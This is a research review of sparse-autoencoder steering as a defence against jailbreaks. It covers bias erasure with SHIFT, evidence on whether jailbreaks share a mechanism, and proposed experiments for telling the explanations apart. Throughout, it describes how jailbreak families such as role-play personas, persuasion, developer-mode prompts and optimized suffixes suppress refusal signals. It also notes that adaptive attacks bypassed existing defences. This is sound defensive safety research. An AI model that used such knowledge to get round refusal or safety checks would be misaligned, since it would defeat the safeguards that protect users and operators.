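SHIFT removed almost all of the dependence on gender without balanced data. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons, the model's own coordinates, because they could interpret almost none of them. The SAE therefore helped by separating gender from occupation well enough for someone to delete one and keep the other, which must be possible for the invariance explanation to hold.

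It also needs sparse selection to find the right features, and SHIFT doesn't support this. SHIFT first selects a sparse set of features by their causal effects, and 82% of the features it kept were irrelevant to the task. A better selection rule couldn't have fixed this using the training data alone, because the biographies and labels would have been exactly the same if the task had been to identify gender, with occupation as the shortcut. The person would then have had to delete the opposite features.

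### Choosing which signal to delete

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) made this reversal by turning SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. In one version, a language model, instead of a person, rates how closely each feature relates to gender and to the occupations. The other version trains a second probe to predict the shortcut and deletes the features that contribute most to that probe.

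The biased classifier relied mostly on gender on Pythia-70M, as before, but mostly on occupation on Gemma 2 2B, which left little gender bias to remove. So for Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues deleted the occupation features instead and treated gender as the signal to keep. These are the best results for professors and nurses with any of their SAEs.

| Model | Deleted signal | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
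|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Gender | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Occupation | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |

The method worked equally well in both directions, so it can't determine which signal is spurious. The experimenters decided that, either in their instructions to the language model or in the labels for the second probe.

To compare SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues divide the improvement from deleting features by the largest improvement possible:

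score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

By this measure, the original SHIFT result without further training scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Some later scores are far lower. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, ICML 2026) compared one large SAE with two ways of combining eight smaller ones on Pythia-70M. Deleting the 20 features that contributed most to a gender probe gave scores between 0.003 and 0.066 for four pairs of occupations.

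Duplicated features may be part of the problem. The lowest scores came from combining SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that such a combination contains more than 20 similar gender features, and that enough of them remain after deletion to preserve the bias. But Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% accuracy on Pythia-70M with one TopK SAE, so a single layer can be enough if the SAE is suitable. Even when the shortcut is known, success depends a lot on the SAE and on how many features are deleted.

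The SAE also has to contain the shortcut as a feature. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, repeated the professor and nurse experiment with SAEs cut to an eighth of their features. Worst-group accuracy was only 48.6%, and further training raised it to just 57.1%. Full SAEs trained further on text resembling the biographies reached 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary SAEs. These last two figures may not be fully comparable, because Muhamed and colleagues chose features using gender labels, while the ordinary SAEs' scores are identical to those that Marks and colleagues got with human judgement.

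Choosing features by their causal effects may not always be best. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, deleted SAE features from Gemma 2 9B to reduce demographic bias. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output worked better for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while choosing them by correlation worked better for bias related to education.

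### Deleting the words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the simpler objection that similar results don't require an SAE. An ordinary probe trained on the biased biographies, with pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" deleted, reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training.

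They also checked where SHIFT's improvement came from. Ten of the 55 deleted features belonged to the SAE at the model's embedding layer, where activations represent individual tokens before the model has combined them. Deleting only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, while deleting only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. SHIFT may therefore have mostly removed the words themselves rather than a more abstract idea of gender.

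A commenter on the post accepted the criticism and worried that SHIFT might fail wherever deleting words fails. The commenter saw only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally, but pointed out that SHIFT can reveal a shortcut nobody had noticed, whereas deleting a shortcut's words requires already knowing about it.

Deleting words requires the same human knowledge as SHIFT, so the objection doesn't weaken the lesson about where that knowledge comes from, but it does make the experiment less relevant to unseen jailbreaks. The equivalent defence against a jailbreak wrapper would be to strip out its template, which stops that wrapper but not an attack that rephrases the request. A sparse defence is only worthwhile if its features capture something that can't be deleted from the text.

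In CC-Delta, no person marks which features are irrelevant. Its prompt pairs can't replace that judgment, because they don't show which of a jailbreak wrapper's effects make the model comply. Having labels for the shortcut doesn't guarantee success either. Fomin deleted shortcut features from a prompt classifier and gained less than a point. SHIFT gained 27 points, but on a task where the experimenters had built in one dominant shortcut.

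### Do jailbreaks work in the same way?

If all jailbreaks change the model's behaviour through the same mechanism, a defence may not need to separate good features from bad ones. In 2024, Sarah Ball, Frauke Kreuter and Nina Rimsky found evidence of a shared mechanism in Vicuna 13B. They computed a dense mean-difference vector for each type of jailbreak. The vectors fell into clusters, such as personas, fictional settings and changes of style, but steering with a vector from one cluster also helped prevent jailbreaks from others.

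They also computed a harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Jailbreaks lowered the activation's value along this direction at the end of the request, and effective jailbreaks usually lowered it more. One exception, a jailbreak that asks for a Wikipedia article with a harmful title, was effective but lowered the value less. Its vector also did less to stop other jailbreaks. CC-Delta's fitting data include a similar wrapper that asks for a Wikipedia-style article.

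These results favour the shared-mechanism explanation, because the vectors were dense and nobody had removed attack-specific features from them. They also show that dense steering can transfer between attacks, though it failed on Llama in the CC-Delta experiment. Some of the transfer might come from disturbing the model in general, since a random vector also made the model safer when Lin and colleagues replicated CC-Delta.

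Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained probes on five models to predict, from activations at the prompt's last token, whether an attempt would succeed. On new prompts from attack methods seen in training, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

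Kirch and colleagues then trained probes with each of the ten most successful attacks left out in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, where probes transferred consistently better. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

Another explanation is that the probes learned a shortcut. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median attack succeeded 4% of the time and the best, a developer-mode prompt, 40%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by recognising the attack, unless the data had equal numbers of successes and failures for each attack. Such a probe would do well on familiar attacks and poorly on one left out of training, even if all the attacks worked in the same way.

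Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. With a linear probe, they used ordinary steering, adding or subtracting a multiple of the probe's weights. With a small neural network as the probe, they adjusted each activation in steps along the network's gradient until it predicted that the jailbreak would fail. All the probes could reduce harmful answers, and the small neural network worked best. It did better than fine-tuning the model on the same data and kept MMLU scores close to the original model's.

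So a probe that transferred badly as a predictor still identified signals that affect whether a model complies. But Kirch and colleagues tested these interventions on 100 plain harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that the interventions would stop an unseen jailbreak. The researchers also acknowledge that there might be universal features their probes couldn't detect.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Ball and her co-authors tested whether a change that stops one jailbreak also stops another, while Kirch and colleagues, in their transfer test, checked whether the same pattern predicts success for both. A vector that acts downstream of the attacks could stop both, as in the earlier example with a refusal signal, even if a probe trained on one couldn't predict the other's success.

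### Harmfulness and refusal

Several groups have studied the refusal direction, a direction in activation space that controls whether the model refuses. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) reviews two 2025 searches for features in earlier layers that influence the refusal signal.

Lee, Breck and Arditi looked for early SAE features that increase later activation along the refusal direction. Steering with these features made the model refuse on three hand-picked prompts. Yeo and colleagues started with SAE features whose directions resemble the refusal direction, then kept those that changed the output most when copied from one prompt to another. Steering with them could cause or prevent refusal. These results don't show that every jailbreak works by changing the features either group found.

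A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. Kumar and Ahuja report that Zou and colleagues (2023) found the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Zhao and others (2025) gave causal evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, in work distinct from the denoising method described earlier. This is consistent with the success of the DeepMind team's dense probe on unseen jailbreaks.

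An invented example shows why the distinction matters for steering. Suppose the refusal signal is normally 0.8 times the harm signal, and the model refuses when the refusal signal exceeds 3. One attack lowers the harm signal by hiding the harm. Another leaves the harm signal unchanged but reduces the multiplier from 0.8 to 0.2.

| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Refusal signal after adding 4 to harm | Refusal signal after adding 3 to refusal |
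|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 7 |
| Attack that hides the harm | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Attack that weakens the link | 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 4 |

Restoring the harm signal stops only the attack that lowered it, while directly raising the refusal signal stops both attacks. A feature that tracked harm perfectly under every attack would be ideal for a detector but could still be a poor choice for steering.

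The first-token features that Lin and colleagues found may work by raising the refusal signal directly, but nobody has shown that they act on the refusal direction.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja argue that a single explanation for all jailbreaks may miss differences between attacks and between kinds of harmful request. In May 2026, they introduced LOCA, a method that looks for the smallest set of changes that would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak. It needs both the jailbreak and the plain version of the request, which the model must have refused. It works as follows:

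1. Line up the tokens of the two prompts by repeating or skipping tokens of the plain request until the lengths match.
2. For each token and each SAE feature direction, estimate how much closer the model's first output token would get to the refusal if the jailbreak's activation took the plain request's value along that direction.
3. Make the change with the best estimate, recalculate, and repeat.

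The estimate in the second step is the rate at which the gap between the two outputs changes as the activation moves along the direction, multiplied by how far the activation has to move. This is much faster than trying every change, but it is only an approximation.

On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed an average of six to eight changes in the early layers to restore refusal. On Gemma 3 27B, it needed about nine in the later layers where it worked. Kumar and Ahuja adapted the methods of Lee and Yeo for comparison, and the adapted versions usually failed even after 20 changes. LOCA did better because it makes a separate estimate for each token and recalculates after every change, and CC-Delta does neither.

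One case study involves a developer-mode jailbreak prompt about illegal weapons. Strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for computer code, both in a middle layer, was enough to make Llama refuse. This suggests that the jailbreak made the request look less harmful and more like a programming task. This explanation is easier to understand than the list of suppressed features for CC-Delta, which includes features related to music artists and health drinks.

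The explanation was less clear in an early layer, where five changes restored refusal but the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature. They also found cases in which LOCA's main measure was misleading, because it counts a jailbreak as refused if the first token matches that of the original refusal.

LOCA chooses new features and tokens for each jailbreak, using the plain request as a guide, so the small number of changes doesn't mean that a defence could use the same six features for every attack. If 100 jailbreaks each needed six features and shared none, a fixed list would have to contain 600.

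### Mediation, sufficiency and necessity

To say that a feature causes refusal can mean several things, and each requires a different test. A mediation test measures how much of one change's effect passes through a particular feature. Marks and colleagues give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers". The model should continue the singular with "is" and the plural with "are", so they measure

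m = log P("are") − log P("is")

A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when the model runs on the singular phrase with that feature set to the value it has on the plural phrase. As an invented example, suppose m is −2 for the singular and 2 for the plural, and that changing one feature raises m for the singular to −0.5. The indirect effect is 1.5, compared with a total effect of 4.

For jailbreaks, the two prompts would be a plain request and an attack, and m would measure how likely the model is to refuse. The invariance explanation predicts that the features CC-Delta selects have a substantial indirect effect under every attack, including unseen ones. The shared-mechanism explanation also predicts that attacks have mediators in common, but these could be directions that a dense vector can modify just as effectively as sparse features.

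The first-token features would probably fail this test for persuasion, because a persuasion prompt also has a first token, so they should stay active.

In a sufficiency test, researchers change some features, keep everything else the same, and check whether the outcome occurs. LOCA's changes were sufficient for refusal on the prompts where it succeeded, at least as judged by the first token. Successful steering is also evidence of sufficiency. But more than one set of changes can be sufficient. A vector that stops every attack may be restoring what each attack removed or pushing the model towards refusal by another route. Sufficiency alone therefore can't distinguish the invariance explanation from the shared-mechanism explanation.

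A necessity test removes the features and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Removing anything can damage a model, so one has to compare the result with that of removing something else of the same size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use the measure

necessity = (accuracy without a random set of the same size − accuracy without the chosen set) / original accuracy

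If a model scores 80% normally, 30% without the chosen set and 70% without a random set, the necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5.

The natural test of the invariance explanation is to remove CC-Delta's features from plain harmful requests and see whether the model stops refusing. Some indirect evidence suggests it wouldn't. Of the 25 features listed for Llama, 19 never fire inside the wrappers used for fitting, yet in Kirch and colleagues' data, even the most successful attack on the same model failed 60% of the time. Some of those failures may have been vague or garbled answers, but if many were refusals, the model can refuse while these features are inactive. Adding the features by steering would then be sufficient for refusal but not necessary for it.

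Different attacks could depend on different features and still use the same mechanism. Li and Subramani looked at which parts of a model matter for each example of ordinary tasks such as addition. Parts that mattered in at least half the examples made up a median of 89% of each example's important parts when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but only 4% when the units were individual neurons. SAE features on Gemma 2 2B were only slightly more consistent than neurons, even though removing a task's features hurt performance on that task much more than on others. If the important features vary this much within one task, they presumably vary between jailbreaks too, including jailbreaks of the same type.

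## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

Most results so far fit more than one explanation. When sparse steering beats dense steering on an unseen attack, selection may have removed wrapper-specific signals, noise or both, or the comparison may have favoured the sparse method. But the explanations predict different results for experiments that change the selection rule, the directions or the prompts.

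| Explanation | Predictions | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Features that shift consistently under every attack transfer better than features selected from pooled data. Restoring them brings back refusals under unseen attacks. | For: on Gemma 9B, dense steering did better on familiar attacks and worse on unseen ones. Against: in the replication by Lin and colleagues, the features that respond to content added no safety. |
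| Regularization | Other ways of reducing noise transfer equally well. The sparse method's lead shrinks as the fitting data grow. | For: Zhao and colleagues improved steering by filtering noise, on tasks with no attacks. Unclear: CC-Delta got worse without its statistical tests, which remove both noise and wrapper-specific signals. |
| Shared mechanism | Most reasonable vectors transfer, including dense ones, and a vector fitted to one kind of attack works on others. | For: dense vectors transferred between kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna 13B. Against: dense steering gained nothing on Llama at the strict limit on ability loss. |
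| Artifact | The lead disappears when both methods get equal tuning, the fitting pairs match in position, garbled answers don't count as safe and the test attacks are more varied. | For: first-token features produced the whole gain in the replication. Against: the lead on Llama against PAIR is too large to come from lucky tuning alone. |

Several of these explanations can be true together. A shared mechanism would explain why a vector fitted to role-play jailbreaks also stops a persuasion attack, but something else must explain why the sparse vector does this better than the dense one.

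Six experiments could help tell the explanations apart. All are proposals, although researchers have run parts of some of them, mostly on other tasks.

### Select features separately for each attack

CC-Delta pools the pairs from all five wrappers before it selects features. An experimenter could instead run the selection separately on each wrapper's 404 pairs and keep only the features that are selected for all five and shift in the same direction under each. The invariance explanation predicts that this intersection will beat pooled selection on unseen attacks. It may do slightly worse on familiar attacks, since it drops features that help only on those. If the two methods do equally well, the wrapper-specific features that pooling includes do little harm.

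The experimenter would have to either apply the 95% filter to the pairs from all wrappers pooled together or drop it. A feature that responds reliably to a wrapper shifts in nearly all of that wrapper's pairs, so filtering each wrapper separately would remove the features the experimenter wants to find.

The intersection will also be smaller than the pooled set. If a feature has an independent 80% chance of passing under each wrapper, it passes under all five only about a third of the time. Any benefit could then come from steering with fewer features, so pooled selection should be limited to the same number. A third condition could start from the intersection and add back features found only by pooled selection. If the invariance explanation is right, adding them should improve the defense against the fitted wrappers but weaken it against unseen attacks.

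The vectors need to be the same length, because a longer vector can make the model look safer for reasons unrelated to the vector's direction. In the replication, lengthening even a random vector made the model safer. The usual remedy is to divide each vector by its own length and multiply by the target length. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, builds a vector from the few directions along which fine-tuning changed the activations most, then rescales it this way to match the length of the ordinary mean-difference vector.

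Vectors of equal length can reduce ability by different amounts, so a second comparison should adjust the strength of each vector until all of them cause the same loss, then compare safety. Assogba and colleagues instead set an upper limit on the loss, and the result can depend on that limit. Against PAIR on Gemma 2B, CC-Delta leads dense steering by 0.675 to 0.484 when no ability score may fall by more than 0.25. When the limit is 0.50, dense steering is slightly ahead, by 0.939 to 0.929, but its average ability score is lower, at 0.403 against 0.479. Comparing the methods at the same average ability would show whether either has a safety advantage there.

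Even a perfect intersection keeps whatever the five wrappers have in common, and all five put text before the request, which changes the request's position. Adding more wrappers wouldn't solve this, because CC-Delta can learn only from wrappers that do the same. These models process text from left to right, so text after the request can't affect the activations on the request's tokens. An attack that only adds a suffix, such as GCG, would therefore give a difference of zero for every feature.

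### Replace the sparse autoencoder

If sparse steering works by reducing noise, other methods that reduce noise should transfer just as well. Replacing only the SAE in CC-Delta with one of these methods would test this.

Principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most, are one possible replacement. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) compares them with SAE features and raw activations in a neural network that simulates fluid flow. With the same steering procedure, the main measure of improvement was 26.1% for SAE features, 16.0% for principal components and 4.1% for raw activations. Principal components achieved a little over half of the SAE's lead over raw activations. A fluid simulator is very different from a chat model, but the same experimental design would work for both.

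CC-Delta's 95% filter would delete every principal component, because a component almost never has exactly the same value in two prompts. The experimenter would first have to drop the filter for both methods or count only shifts above some minimum size.

A random dictionary avoids this problem if its features are still sparse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version fixes the decoder columns at random directions and trains the rest of the SAE. Another fixes the encoder weights at random values and trains the decoder, so chance largely determines which contexts activate each feature. A third lets the decoder columns move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

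These partly random SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs on classification with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour. Good scores on such tests therefore don't show that an SAE has found the model's real concepts. In a simulation with known concepts, where some were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the concepts while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, which Assogba and colleagues used for Llama, recovered 43%.

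For CC-Delta, the version with a fixed decoder would test something different from the version with a fixed encoder, because the method uses the encoder to choose features and the decoder to build the vector.

| Replacement | What it changes | What equal transfer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random decoder | The directions are random, but features can still learn when to activate | The decoder columns don't need to represent concepts |
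| Random encoder | The directions are learned, but activation patterns are mostly random | Selection doesn't need features that track concepts |
| Principal components | A small set of directions replaces the overcomplete dictionary | Undoing superposition isn't necessary |
| Shrunken dense vector | There is no dictionary at all | Reducing noise is enough |

The random decoder is a demanding control. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary has 73,728 columns. If the columns point in uniformly random directions, the closest one to any given direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it. So no single column is likely to represent a chosen concept well, although a sum of many columns could come closer.

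To shrink a dense vector, one reduces the coordinates that the data estimate poorly. Shrinking every coordinate by the same factor would achieve nothing, because a higher steering strength would undo it. A simple rule multiplies coordinate k by

max(0, 1 − sₖ² / (N Dₖ²))

where Dₖ is the mean difference in that coordinate, sₖ is its standard deviation across pairs and N is the number of pairs. With 2,020 pairs and a standard deviation of 1, a mean of 0.10 keeps 95% of its value, a mean of 0.03 keeps 45%, and a mean of 0.02 becomes zero. If this vector transfers as well as CC-Delta at equal length and equal ability, that would favour the regularization explanation.

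Random controls are only useful if they are strong enough and the experimenter repeats them. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered a small Qwen model with arbitrary SAE features, and its rate of harmful answers stayed at about 90%. But the control's side effect on general questions was only 1.0% on their measure, compared with 26.4% for their method, so the control may have been too weak. Fomin used repeated controls, comparing the removal of directions that identify a dataset with the removal of ten random sets of directions. The random results had a spread of only 0.13 points, so the loss from removing the chosen directions was clearly more than chance.

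Zhao and colleagues tried the reverse experiment, amplifying the SAE features that their method had not selected and then computing new steering vectors. Steering generally got worse, though not always, perhaps because some useful information was spread over features outside the selected set. They call the unselected features noise, but these could include random variation, a stable but irrelevant signal, or both. The result therefore supports filtering but doesn't show which of these the filter removes.

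Before running these tests, a quicker check could show whether there is much noise to remove. One would split the 404 requests into two halves, keep all five wrappers in each half, and compute a dense vector from each. If the cosine between the two vectors is 0.98, noise makes up about 2% of each vector's squared length, and about 1% for a vector fitted to all the data. Removing so little noise could hardly explain a large advantage for sparse selection. If the cosine is 0.5, the regularization explanation becomes much more plausible.

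The same calculation with a different split tests the invariance explanation. If dense steering picks up wrapper-specific signals, vectors fitted to the same requests in different wrappers should point in noticeably different directions. If the vectors are nearly identical, feature selection has few wrapper-related signals to remove, apart from any that all the wrappers share. Neither calculation requires the model to generate text.

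### Put the requests in harmless wrappers

CC-Delta compares a request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak, so the presence of a jailbreak and the request's position in the prompt change together. To separate them, a third version of each prompt could put harmless text of the same length as the jailbreak, such as part of a recipe or an encyclopedia article, before the request.

| Feature | Request alone | After harmless text | In a jailbreak | Shift from request alone | Shift from harmless text |
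|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmfulness | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Persona | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 | −6 |

Comparing the jailbreak with the harmless wrapper removes the first feature and keeps the second. The persona feature also remains, because the recipe has no persona. A harmless wrapper with a friendly librarian persona would reduce or remove that feature's shift too. The best set of harmless wrappers therefore matches the jailbreaks in length, layout and tone, and leaves out only the parts that push the model to ignore its safety training.

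The experimenter would select features twice, once by comparing plain requests with jailbreaks and once by comparing plain requests with harmless wrappers. If the two lists largely match, the features track position or context rather than jailbreaking. Two random lists of 25 features out of 131,072 would share about 0.005 features on average, so even a small overlap would be unlikely to arise by chance. Comparing lists selected from two halves of the jailbreak data would show how much overlap to expect if both lists measured the same thing.

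This is worth checking because most of the top features for Llama have descriptions unrelated to harm and very similar activation levels. The descriptions alone are weak evidence, since *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a gap between how easy SAE features are to interpret and how useful they are for steering. The similar activation levels and the first-token features in the replication are better evidence.

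The defence could still be useful if the lists match, since first-token features did improve safety in the replication. The decisive test is to refit both CC-Delta and dense steering with the harmless wrappers in place of the plain requests. If the sparse method still does better on unseen attacks, position isn't the reason. If its lead disappears, the original lead depended on a difference that has little to do with jailbreaking.

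### Restore the features under an unseen attack

Steering adds the same vector whether or not an attack has changed the selected features. Restoring them is a more direct test of how the attack works. The experimenter runs the attack, sets each selected feature to the value it had in the plain request, and checks whether the model refuses. This is a mediation test, and a natural measure is

share recovered = (refusals after restoring − refusals under attack) / (refusals of plain requests − refusals under attack)

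If the model refuses 95% of plain requests, 35% under the attack, and 65% under the attack with the features restored to their values on plain requests, then restoring the features recovers 30 of the 60 percentage points lost, or half. Comparing this share with the effect of steering would help separate the explanations.

| Effect of restoring | Effect of steering | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
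| Recovers many refusals | Stops the attack | The attack works partly by changing these features, as the invariance explanation requires |
| Recovers few refusals | Stops the attack | The vector pushes the model towards refusal by another route |
| Recovers few refusals | Fails | The features matter only for the wrappers in the fitting data, or not at all |

The invariance explanation requires a large recovery under every attack, so a large recovery under one wouldn't be enough to support it. The experiment also needs a control that restores the same number of other features that the attack changed by similar amounts. Otherwise the result might only show that undoing part of any attack weakens it.

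Features that respond clearly to a prompt may have little effect on the answer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly track the input from those that mainly affect the output, and argues that good steering depends on choosing the right ones. Because CC-Delta selects features from prompts alone, it cannot directly distinguish the two kinds.

Few Shot JSON is the easiest unseen attack to test this way, because it contains the original request and the experimenter can match tokens. Persuasion and payload splitting leave no matching words. For these attacks, the experimenter could use the markers that a chat model's template adds after the user's message, since they appear in every prompt. However, Assogba and colleagues avoid changing special tokens because they fall outside the kind of text their SAEs reconstruct. The experimenter would probably need an SAE trained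 on chat transcripts.

It would also help to know how a change at one layer affects later ones. Morise measured this in a task where Llama writes questions about a topic. He added a steering vector to a single token's activation at layer 16, then compared the SAE features at later layers with those typical of the desired kind of question. The effect was still visible at layer 31, and the steering strength that worked best was similar across layers. Little of the effect carried over to the next token, so a lasting effect required steering at every step.

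Repeating the same measurement under role-play, persuasion and payload splitting would test the shared-mechanism explanation. If a vector moves the later layers towards refusal by about the same amount under all three, the attacks probably leave the same refusal mechanism intact. If the effect varies a lot, success on one attack is weaker evidence of success on the others.

### Score garbled answers and harmless requests separately

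A defence can appear to generalize because it breaks the model's answers to any unusual prompt. In the CC-Delta experiment, some models scored near 99% on safety but near zero on fluency, and the fluency test used only plain requests. Experimenters should therefore score the answers to the attacks and count refusals separately from nonsense.

Ding and colleagues did this on 900 harmful requests set in plausible contexts, such as managing a film's funding. Their own method finds the features that support the harmful answer the model has begun to write, sets them to zero, and strengthens features typical of refusals. The table gives the percentage of answers of each type for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model without the usual chat training.

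| Method | Harmful | Clear refusal | Other safe answer | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Amplifying refusal features | 65.0 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Features chosen by correlation | 43.7 | 23.7 | 12.3 | 20.3 |
| Ding and colleagues' method | 26.3 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 |

Amplifying refusal features reduced harmful answers by 25 points, but mostly because the text collapsed, and clear refusals became slightly rarer. With features chosen by correlation, refusals and collapsed answers both rose by 20 points. Counting only harmful answers would make both methods look considerably better than they are.

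The test should also check whether the defended model still helps with harmless requests. Assogba and colleagues gave each defended model 16,072 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. As safety rose, the share of these prompts that the models answered fell more slowly than their scores for fluency or for following instructions. This is reassuring, but the prompts contained no jailbreak wrappers, so a model that had learned to refuse anything after a long role-play introduction could still pass.

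A better test would put harmless requests into the same templates as the attacks and rewrite others with the same persuasion techniques. If the defended model refuses to explain how to bake bread because the request is in a role-play template, the defence responds to the template. Failures across all the templates and persuasion techniques would suggest that the model has become worse at following instructions in general.

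Ding and colleagues pair each harmful prompt with a similar safe one. For example, one harmful prompt about film funding asks how to disguise the source of money, and its safe version asks about legitimate marketing. Their method refused too many of the safe prompts. A gated version, which steers only when a prompt's features resemble those of harmful prompts, kept these refusals close to the original model's level, and harmful answers barely rose, from 26.3% to 26.7%. But the gate has to detect harmful prompts, so it could fail on an unfamiliar attack. A comparison of sparse and dense steering should either leave out gates or use the same one for both.

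### Tune both methods equally

CC-Delta has two parameters to tune and dense steering has one, so the sparse method has more chances to score well by luck. Suppose all configurations are equally good and each measured safety score has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten configurations will then look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 points.

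That extra point matters for close results, such as the 0.4-point difference between the methods on Gemma 9B, but not for the large gap on Llama against PAIR. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues has a similar imbalance. They tried seven numbers of features and five scale factors for Llama, so they compared up to 35 versions of each denoised vector with one ordinary vector. Most of the reported gains were 4 to 16 percentage points on 50 prompts, where 4 points is two answers.

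Dense steering could have a second setting to tune, either the number of principal components it keeps or the amount of shrinkage, so that the same number of combinations is tried for each method. Dense steering should also have its own choice of layer and tokens, instead of using CC-Delta's layer.

The data for these choices must not include the attacks in the final test. Qian and colleagues followed this rule when they tested whether a detector works on new jailbreak methods. They set every alarm threshold using only known attacks, then kept it fixed when testing on the attack they had left out. For steering, one could choose the settings on an attack type that is in neither the fitting data nor the final test. If CC-Delta keeps its lead under these conditions, unequal tuning can't explain it.

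### Attack families as the unit of analysis

The seven unseen attacks in the main experiment belong to only about three independent families: five are variants of persuasion, and the other two are Few Shot JSON and payload splitting. That is a small sample for judging whether sparse steering works better on new kinds of attack, even though the seven attacks gave more than 2,600 test prompts.

If neither method has an advantage, each is equally likely to win on a given family, and the chance that the sparse method wins on all three is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. This is the one-sided p-value, and it is well above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Counting PAIR as a fourth family would lower it only to 1/16, and PAIR may not be entirely separate from persuasion, since it also works by rewriting requests. To get below the cutoff, the sparse method would need to win on five families out of five (p = 1/32),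 or on at least seven out of eight if it loses on one (p ≈ 0.035).

Using four models doesn't multiply the number of families by four, since all the models faced the same attacks. It does show whether the result depends on the model. More prompts per family don't solve the problem either. Let F be the number of families and n the number of prompts in each. The standard error of the average lead is

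√(B²/F + W²/(Fn))

where B is the standard deviation of the true lead between families and W is the standard deviation between prompts within a family. For illustration, suppose that B is 10 points and W is 50.

| Families | Prompts per family | Total prompts | Standard error of the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 404 | 1,212 | 5.9 points |
| 3 | 4,040 | 12,120 | 5.8 points |
| 12 | 101 | 1,212 | 3.2 points |

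Ten times as many prompts would make almost no difference, while spreading the original number over twelve families would nearly halve the error.

CC-Delta's Wilcoxon test treats the 2,020 pairs in the fitting data as independent, but each of the 404 requests appears five times and each of the five wrappers appears 404 times. Features can therefore look more reliably connected to jailbreaking than they are. Resampling whole requests and whole wrappers would account for this repetition, though five wrappers are too few for a precise estimate.

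Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods, leaving out one at a time, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the left-out methods, so the attack was the unit of analysis. The interval for their window-based detector's detection rate was wide, from 33.5% to 62.7%, even though the experiment covered 330 combinations of model, data and attack.

A similar experiment for steering would first group attacks into families by how they change the prompt. Persona role-play, format tricks, persuasion, splitting or encoding words, translation, optimized suffixes and gradual multi-turn attacks would be reasonable candidates. The experimenter should fix the groups before seeing any results, then:

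1. Leave out one family completely.
2. Fit sparse and dense steering to some of the remaining families and tune both on the others.
3. Test both on new requests under the family left out, at equal average ability.
4. Record one number for that family, the sparse method's lead in safety.
5. Repeat for every family and analyze the resulting numbers, giving each family equal weight.

CC-Delta could use only the wrapper families for fitting, but persuasion, encoding and suffixes could still be used for tuning and testing. The experiment would therefore need several distinct wrapper families rather than more versions of the same persona prompt. The repeated fits would share much of their data, so the results wouldn't be fully independent and the p-values would be approximate.

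An attack's label may not show how new the attack is to the model. Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset understates the problem when the remaining ones were built in a similar way. Qian and colleagues measured how far the activations under each new attack lay from those of the closest known attack, and this distance correlated at 0.98 with how often their detector flagged the attack. One could compare the same distance with the safety of each steering method. If the invariance explanation is right, dense steering should get worse with distance and sparse steering should hold up better. If attacks share a mechanism, both could work well even on distant attacks.

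Even a clear win in this test wouldn't show that the defence holds up against attackers who adapt to it. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks bypassed twelve recent defences.
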